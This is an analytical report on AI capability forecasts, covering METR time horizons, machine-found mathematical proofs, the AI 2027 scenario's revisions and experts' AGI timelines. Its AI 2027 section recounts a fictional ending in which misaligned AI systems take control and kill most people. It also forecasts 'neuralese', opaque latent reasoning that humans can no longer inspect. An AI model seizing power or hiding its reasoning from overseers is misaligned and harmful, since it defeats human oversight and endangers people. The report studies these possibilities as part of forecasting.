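The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 15 hours and k is 0.86, the model succeeds at 91% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 23% of sixty-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore three hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Time horizons don't measure how long the model itself takes, which may be a few minutes.

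METR reported in November 2026 that the 50% time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

These numbers have several weaknesses. Tasks that take a person a week are expensive to time, so there are few of them, and the estimates for the best models depend on a handful of results. The people METR times are skilled but usually new to the particular program, and someone who had worked on it for years might need a fraction of the time. The tasks also have to be self-contained enough to score, while much real software work depends on undocumented code and on what colleagues want, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an engineer for three days.

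The measure is still useful for testing forecasts. In its 2026 survey about AGI dates, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and within half an hour of the other two.

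The panel also forecast when a model's 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the best public models of November 2026 had 80% horizons of five or six hours. One more doubling would take them past eight hours in the first half of 2027. This estimate is rough because the two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' median to be right.

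### Whether forecasters really were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, argues that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that when a leader says something will happen in six months, it will take six to eighteen.

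Besides FrontierMath and time horizons, he uses figures such as these:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, and most others less | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

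Todd includes his own mistakes, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly because he put too much weight on progress slowing to its pre-2024 pace. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, though it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The errors Todd lists are real, but the date of the comparison makes forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress more than they did. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of that year could already have proved too low, but not too high, because AI still had two months to reach the predicted number. The imbalance is much greater for 2030 forecasts. The 2025 panel also expected that by 2030 self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips and AI would use 7% of the country's electricity. If those numbers are too high, nobody will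 know for years. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

The measures also overlap, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all test skills that developers can train by checking answers automatically. That training worked better than people expected, so forecasts for all three were too low. Todd also looks at the wider economy, where cautious forecasts did well. He and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

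Other forecasts have been too high. In the survey for 2025, people overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH but overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers resist doctored pictures. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found a similar split in a forecasting tournament on the site Metaculus. Forecasters there underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, and to a lesser extent economic measures.

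Todd's ranking of the groups is also not fully settled. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in the panel's first surveys, but by the spring of 2026 they expected slightly more, forecasting a higher time horizon for the end of the year and earlier dates for eight-hour tasks and AGI.

His rule for company leaders seems about right for short forecasts, though an outcome can easily fall within a range that runs from the stated time to three times as long. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, nothing close to that had happened across the software industry. The rule is much less informative about AGI. For a leader who said in early 2025 that AGI was two years away, it gives a range of 2027 to 2031, and nobody has yet been able to test the rule over a period that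 long.

The case that forecasters have underestimated progress is strong for mathematics and programming, moderate for revenue, and weak for the rest of the economy. A person could reasonably move an AGI date earlier on this evidence, but by less than the mathematics results alone would suggest. AGI also requires kinds of work that can't be checked automatically, and forecasters have the least track record on those.

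### How machine proofs differ from mathematicians' own

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration, which Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but objected to companies racing to do so. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which takes time and depends on people working together.

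The medallists were mainly writing about what mathematics is for. Collas (2026) quotes the topologist William Thurston, who had earlier expressed the same view, writing that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. A proof can fail to provide understanding even if a person would take every step in it, so the medallists' complaint isn't evidence that machine reasoning differs structurally from human reasoning. Evidence of such a difference would have to come from the proofs and from how the machines found them.

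The length of the Riemann proof is its most obvious oddity, but it is poor evidence that machines reason differently from humans. Formal proofs are nearly always longer than ordinary ones, because a computer needs every step that a human reader would fill in. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by theoretical computer scientists, calls the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. Alpöge's code also relies directly only on Lean's standard library, so it had to prove from scratch any known theorem it needed that the library lacked, where a human author would have cited the theorem in a line. Nobody yet knows how much of the 17 million lines is new mathematics.

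Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis uses many things that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. Schut and colleagues found something similar in chess, where AlphaZero combined familiar ideas more freely than grandmasters do. At first glance, Keating thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different.

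As Alpöge describes it, the argument is closer to human work. He says it develops one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem. Stepanov's method needs a notion of multiplicity, which counts how many times over an expression equals zero, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising analogy, and Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of a known construction. A number theorist can recognise each of these parts, though the combination astonished Alpöge.

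The search for a proof looks much less human. OpenAI's system ran on the order of 10,000 copies of a model at once on Navier–Stokes, and they reached a proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read without a break. OpenAI's staff guided the agents by giving different groups different versions of the problem, moving more agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and passing the best ideas between groups. The staff had started because of a rumour that someone else had solved two Millennium problems, which was a useful hint that such problems were within reach.

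The clearest difference so far is that an author can now publish a correct proof without understanding it. Alpöge says he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics around his proof. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it anyway. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was very excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no person fully understands it yet.

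Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks objections of this kind will not hold up over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept proofs that no one person can fully grasp, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages and took decades. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret machine proofs together in the same way. The comparison is fair about length, but the people who wrote each part of the classification understood it at the time, whereas mathematicians reading Claude's proof have to work out the reasons afterwards.

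Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are trying to turn the code of Claude's proof into shorter explanations that specialists can follow. Whether they succeed will be better evidence about machine reasoning than the proof's length is. If the proof can be rewritten in a few hundred pages of ordinary mathematics, then Claude found it in an unusual way, but its reasoning is of a kind that people can use. If every attempt to shorten it fails, and the argument holds only because of millions of separate steps with no idea connecting them, then the proof really is unlike those of human mathematicians.

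## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Most AGI forecasts give a date without describing how AI will get there, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible route month by month, including a change in how AI reasons. The team has since publicly revised its dates four times, once to later years and then three times to earlier ones.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

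Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He was known as a forecaster for a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote before ChatGPT existed and which got a good deal right about the next four years. It also got some things wrong, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that hadn't come by 2025.

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, retells the newer scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk. Its main steps are:

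1. During 2025 and 2026, AI gets better at coding. By early 2026, it makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as people alone would manage.
2. In early 2027, the leading company, a fictional one called OpenBrain, comes close to automating all of its coding. China steals the weights of its model, which tightens the race.
3. Over the rest of 2027, AI takes over AI research as well. Better systems do faster research, which produces the next system sooner.
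4. About a year after it automates coding, AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task, a level the authors call superintelligence.

The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and by 2030 AI systems with their own goals run nearly everything and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

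Lifland explains why AI 2027 couldn't simply depict the most likely event for each month. If some wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the most likely version of every month leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%, so a story with none would be too tame.

AI 2027 describes slightly faster progress than its authors expected. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when it came out, and the others had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander, the co-author who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading it as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. Many readers, including several newspapers, took 2027 as the median anyway, and the authors added a correction to the scenario in November 2025.

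### The forecast that AI will stop thinking in words

In the scenario, OpenBrain's automated researchers make a breakthrough in March 2027 that lets a model pass its internal numbers from one step to the next instead of writing its thoughts as text. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". Silver and Sutton also expect this kind of latent reasoning, and the scenario cites the experiment by Hao and colleagues as an early version. Staff can no longer check the model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, and have to ask it for a summary. In the slowdown ending, the safer design goes back to thinking in English.

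AI 2027 suggested that companies hadn't adopted the method by 2025 because it made training inefficient and the gains were small, and guessed that this balance would change by 2027. It also allowed for other routes to much the same result, such as models that think in an efficient artificial language that people can't follow.

As of early December 2026, no developer has disclosed that this has happened, but it isn't due for another three months. The public record is also incomplete. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it hasn't released. Anthropic has published little about how they work.

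### What the authors mean by each milestone

The team avoids the term AGI in its forecasts and uses milestones with narrower definitions. Three of them matter most here:

- An automated coder can do all of an AI company's coding. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the research as well. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
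- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats leading human specialists at almost every kind of mental work. This is close to AGI but more demanding than most definitions, which compare AI with ordinary adults or professionals.

Automating the coding wouldn't by itself make research enormously faster, because a team that can write any program instantly still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. The second milestone therefore depends on research taste, which means skill at choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. If a team learns something useful from one experiment in ten, and better taste raises that to two in ten, it learns twice as much using the same chips.

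Like HLMI, all three milestones are defined by results, so apart from the passage on neuralese, these forecasts say nothing about structural differences.

### titotal's criticism of the first model

The scenario came with a model that forecast when a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique that focused mainly on the model's structure.

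One of the model's two methods used METR's time horizons. It extended an 80% horizon of 15 minutes along a curve to estimate when the horizon would reach the length a superhuman coder seemed to need. Lifland set that length at ten years of work, while Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with him, set it at a month and a half.

The AI 2027 forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth in AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete), where each doubling takes the same time. They gave about 40% to "superexponential" growth, where each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling took five months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The horizon would therefore be infinite after 50 months, whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

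A superexponential curve makes the other inputs matter much less. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. If the horizon doubled every five months, it would reach Lifland's length about 32 months after Jurkovic's, but on this curve the gap would be less than nine months.

titotal showed that very different curves fit the past data about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and another gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The critique also objected that every simulation started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own figures had wide error bars, and that the written description of the model didn't match the code in places.

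Lifland had checked the critique for errors before it was published. He accepted some of the points and agreed to make changes, but disagreed about method. The team's main argument for the curve is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, so the trend has to bend upwards at some stage. That is a good reason to expect a bend, but it doesn't show that the bend starts now, and the forecast date depends on when it starts. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential in a later version of the model, the automated coder arrived in 2034, five years later than with his preferred curve.

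### Later in December 2025, earlier in April 2026

The team replaced the model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Using Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, for these reasons:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
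| New estimates of how time horizons grow | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, which the old model ignored | About 1 year |

The largest change corrects a mistake in the old model, which implied that if AI made researchers twice as productive forever, software would improve twice as fast forever. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. The old code also had a bug in how it estimated AI's help between 2025 and full automation, a part of the model that titotal had also questioned. The team says these corrections moved the date more than any news about AI did, so the December delay is weak evidence that AI was progressing slowly.

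Lifland's own forecast moved from 2030 to 2032, a smaller change than the model's, because he had never fully trusted the first model and had added time for unknown mistakes.

The new model also made an explosive acceleration after full automation less likely. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months, infinitely many would fit within about 13 months, unless the process hit a limit first. In the new model's middle case, where only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so fewer than three would fit in the same 13 months. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings still got faster.

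By the following spring, the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

One reason was that METR had improved its measurements and tested new models, which led the team to cut its estimate of how long the time horizon took to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this judgement alone removes roughly six months from the forecast.

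### The uplift model of August 2026

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, so the team looked for a measure with a clearer finishing line. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, chose coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at a leading company. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the useful part is uplift minus one, and they assume that this part grows exponentially. The simplest version needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's estimates were:

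- uplift in August 2026: 2
- uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder: 20
- time for uplift minus one to double: 5 months

Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, the doublings take 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Uplift now | Target | Doubling time | Months needed | Automated coder |
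|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure from the middle case of the team's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. This small effect is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where the target was the most disputed input. The doubling time and today's uplift matter much more, and researchers have trouble measuring uplift.

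The low values in the table come from experiments in which METR had open-source developers do some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools and estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for developers who had also been in the first study and by 4% for new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who rely on AI tend to avoid a study that makes them work without it.

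Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher numbers, with a typical answer of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. If those answers are right, uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later survey was about an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, since the first covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. If people exaggerate by the same amount each time, the estimated doubling time would still be fairly accurate, but nobody has checked whether they do.

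A third approach starts from the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that AI coding tools have more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and that assumption about each line's value is doubtful because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

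The team's full forecasts also use time horizons and company revenue, and allow uplift to grow faster as automation spreads. For the automated coder they were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

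After three revisions in sixteen months, Lifland's forecast had returned to about the date he gave for the slightly harder milestone when the scenario came out. The three forecasters disagree far more about how slow progress could be than about how fast it could be.

Kokotajlo became more confident when all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be, because the same person chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results.

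The same update clarified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The team had previously been inconsistent about this. So if a government halted AI research in 2027, the resulting delay to the automated coder would not show that anyone's median forecast was wrong.

### How closely events had followed the scenario

The team also estimates how fast real events are moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace. It estimated about 65% in April 2026 and 70% to 90% in August, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, 27 months after publication. This implies that it arrives after about 20 months in the scenario, around the end of 2026. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

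The average hides large differences. In the team's earlier scoring, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and data centres were much closer to the predictions. The uplift score was low partly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Revenue was at 80% and later overtook the prediction.

Some of the scenario's details held up well. Its chapter for early 2026 is about coding automation, and it puts the leading Chinese company about six months behind the American one, close to the team's August estimate of a seven-month gap. But it also has China merging its AI companies' work into a single national effort by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. The scenario was furthest off on the share of the public that names AI as an important issue, which has barely risen.

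The pace figure is useful for checking the early chapters, in which AI improves gradually, but it is a poor guide to the later ones. AI progress could run at 80% of the scenario's pace until coding is automated and then not speed up at all, if research taste turns out to be much harder to automate.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The team got new evidence on 5 November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had been at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and studying internal data on training, test scores and AI use. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

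The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted Anthropic's models on it, including the unreleased ones, and found that the slope was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, which excluded the newest internal models.

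METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration is due to Anthropic's use of its own models, mostly as assistants to human researchers. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause.

There are several reasons for caution:

- METR's index covers tasks that a computer can easily check, so it may overstate general improvement.
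- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and adding other developers' models gives 1.4.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

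If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, a pace of 1.9 means that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal (80% of 0.9 is 0.72), while a pace of 1.4 means that AI has raised it to only about 1.3. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures team relies on, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The lower result would therefore have surprised few people who follow the subject. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

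Employees' estimates are far higher. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. If the current uplift is 12, the simple August model predicts an automated coder in about four months. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity. Programmers who prepare experiments faster, for example, still have to wait for chips to run them.

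The redactions limit what outsiders can judge. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much", and other critics doubt that METR can be a proper check on a company whose cooperation it needs. But METR does seem willing to disagree with Anthropic. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models hadn't yet crossed its threshold of speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was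 speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### The November revision and Mowshowitz's objection

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher was around 2030.

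They take METR's figures to mean that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of the scenario. They stress that this would require each employee to become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If employees do more work with the same chips, overall progress rises by less than their output.

None of their models had prepared them for this. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have raised the pace that much by November. The team has listed possible reasons why its model was wrong but hasn't reached strong conclusions. In the meantime it used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

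| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations in which AI has raised the pace 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth of uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

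The first method's result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the full model is roughly right, the method keeps only the few fast simulations that the model gave a very low probability in August. If the model is wrong, its account of what happens next may be wrong too. The date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required that AI had raised the pace by a factor of only 1.2 in May. The other methods avoid some of these problems, but they mostly rely on information about one company, much of it from the company's own staff.

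The speed of the change is also a reason for caution. By the team's own scoring, uplift was far behind the scenario earlier in the year, and in November AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of it. AI improved a great deal in between, but the swing is probably also so large because nobody could measure uplift well before. So the estimate could fall again when someone repeats METR's work at another company.

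Mowshowitz, who follows AI news closely and had long expected fast progress, agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks it goes too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown through the end of 2028 and still nobody had built anything close to a superhuman researcher.

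He also objects to the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months that AI was speeding up their work, and he thinks forecasters should have moved their dates then. His objection is partly fair, but companies have an interest in making such claims, and the developers in METR's 2025 study had badly misjudged their own speedup. It was reasonable to wait for an outside group to examine the data. Moving a median by about three years because of one estimate is harder to justify when most of the evidence behind that estimate is secret.

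## Hassabis, LeCun, Marcus and others on what is still missing

The AI Futures team dates AGI mainly by how fast AI research is moving. Many other experts start from an ability that people have and machines lack, then guess how long machines will take to gain it. The entrepreneur Richard Socher's forecasts show how much the date can depend on which abilities are required. *Here's how far we are from AGI*, Varanasi's collection of experts' views from late 2024, reports that Socher expected AI to automate 80% of jobs within three to five years, or by about 2029. He gave a range of 10 to 200 years, or about 2034 to 2224, for AI that learns, sees and moves as people do.

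### Eight dates from Demis Hassabis

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, ran it until this year and is now its chair. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. These are some of his estimates for AGI since the autumn of 2024:

| When he spoke | Estimate | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A decade | About 2034 |
| January 2025 | "A handful of years" | Around 2030 |
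| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031 to 2034 |
| By April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 |
| Late May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

Hassabis's list of missing abilities has changed much less than his predicted dates. When his estimate was a decade, he wanted systems that could plan, remember, use tools and reason about the real world as AlphaGo had reasoned about Go, according to Varanasi in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis explains what needs to happen*. Three months later he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that models still lacked reasoning and hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals and those into steps). By April 2026, his list was continual learning, long-term planning, better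 memory and more consistency, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

Hassabis seems to have changed his mind mostly about how soon researchers will fill these gaps. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as big as AlphaGo or the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

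At Davos in January, Hassabis said that AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also wanted it to have the physical skill of an athlete. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) describes a test he proposed a month later. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

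This test would be hard to run fairly. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, and Einstein had already published one of the theory's central ideas, that gravity and acceleration feel the same, in 1907. Nearly every human would also fail the test. Hassabis answers that some human brains have managed such things, so a system as general as the brain should be able to. His standard for AGI is therefore much more demanding than matching a well-educated adult.

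In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026), a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, accused Hassabis of inconsistency. Hassabis had given a range of 2031 to 2036 at Davos, then 2029 to 2031 at Stanford about four months later. Marcus sided with the more cautious Davos range.

Hassabis doesn't appear to have answered Marcus directly, and his remarks elsewhere conflict. On a podcast quoted by The Decoder, he said his view had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted AGI in twenty years. But in a *Wall Street Journal* profile, reprinted by Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", which is the only one of the two remarks that fits the table.

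Hassabis moved his range by several years in nine months while saying, in The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), that his definition "has never changed". In January he had said that current systems were nowhere near that kind of invention and that solving an existing conjecture, however hard, was not enough. By that standard, even September's Navier–Stokes proof should not have changed his dates very much. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he chose some of his urgent wording to make governments and economists take AGI seriously, which is a reason to discount his latest dates a little.

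### LeCun's case for predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. In January 2024, according to Varanasi, he said that AGI would take "years, if not decades". That October he suggested it might take a decade.

LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model, a part that predicts how a situation will change and what will happen if the system acts. A child who pushes a cup towards the edge of a table knows roughly what will happen next, and learned this by watching and touching things before learning to read. In 2024 he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for some 16,000 hours has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, around fifty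 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. He later lowered the rate to about 2 megabytes a second and raised his figure for the text, which makes the two amounts roughly equal.

The comparison is weak with either number. Most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Also, people who are blind from birth reason as well as anyone else.

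His proposed remedy is a network that learns from video without trying to predict every detail. In outline, it learns like this:

1. One part of the network turns the visible portion of a video into a vector.
2. Another part does the same for a portion that the researchers have hidden.
3. A predictor guesses the hidden portion's vector from the visible one's.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring the guess closer to the real vector, with a safeguard to stop it from giving every video the same vector.

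When a car drives past some trees, the network has to predict where the car will be, but not how each leaf will flutter. To plan, it predicts the results of different sequences of actions and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. Meta trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025 it used robot arms to move unfamiliar objects in labs that weren't in its training data, and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time.

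This is decent evidence that world models help with simple physical tasks, but it doesn't show that proving a theorem or managing a budget requires one. Hassabis also wants world models, and The Decoder reports that he considers combining them with planning a key challenge. He expects language models such as Gemini to be part of the final system, while LeCun expects something else to replace them. If LeCun is right, the first general AI might reason more like a person than today's models do, because it would simulate what happens next instead of describing it in words.

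### Whether small errors add up

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against models that produce one token after another, which he has presented in talks since 2023:

1. Each token has some probability, e, of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers.
2. Once the answer is outside that set, the model can't bring it back.
3. So an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer.

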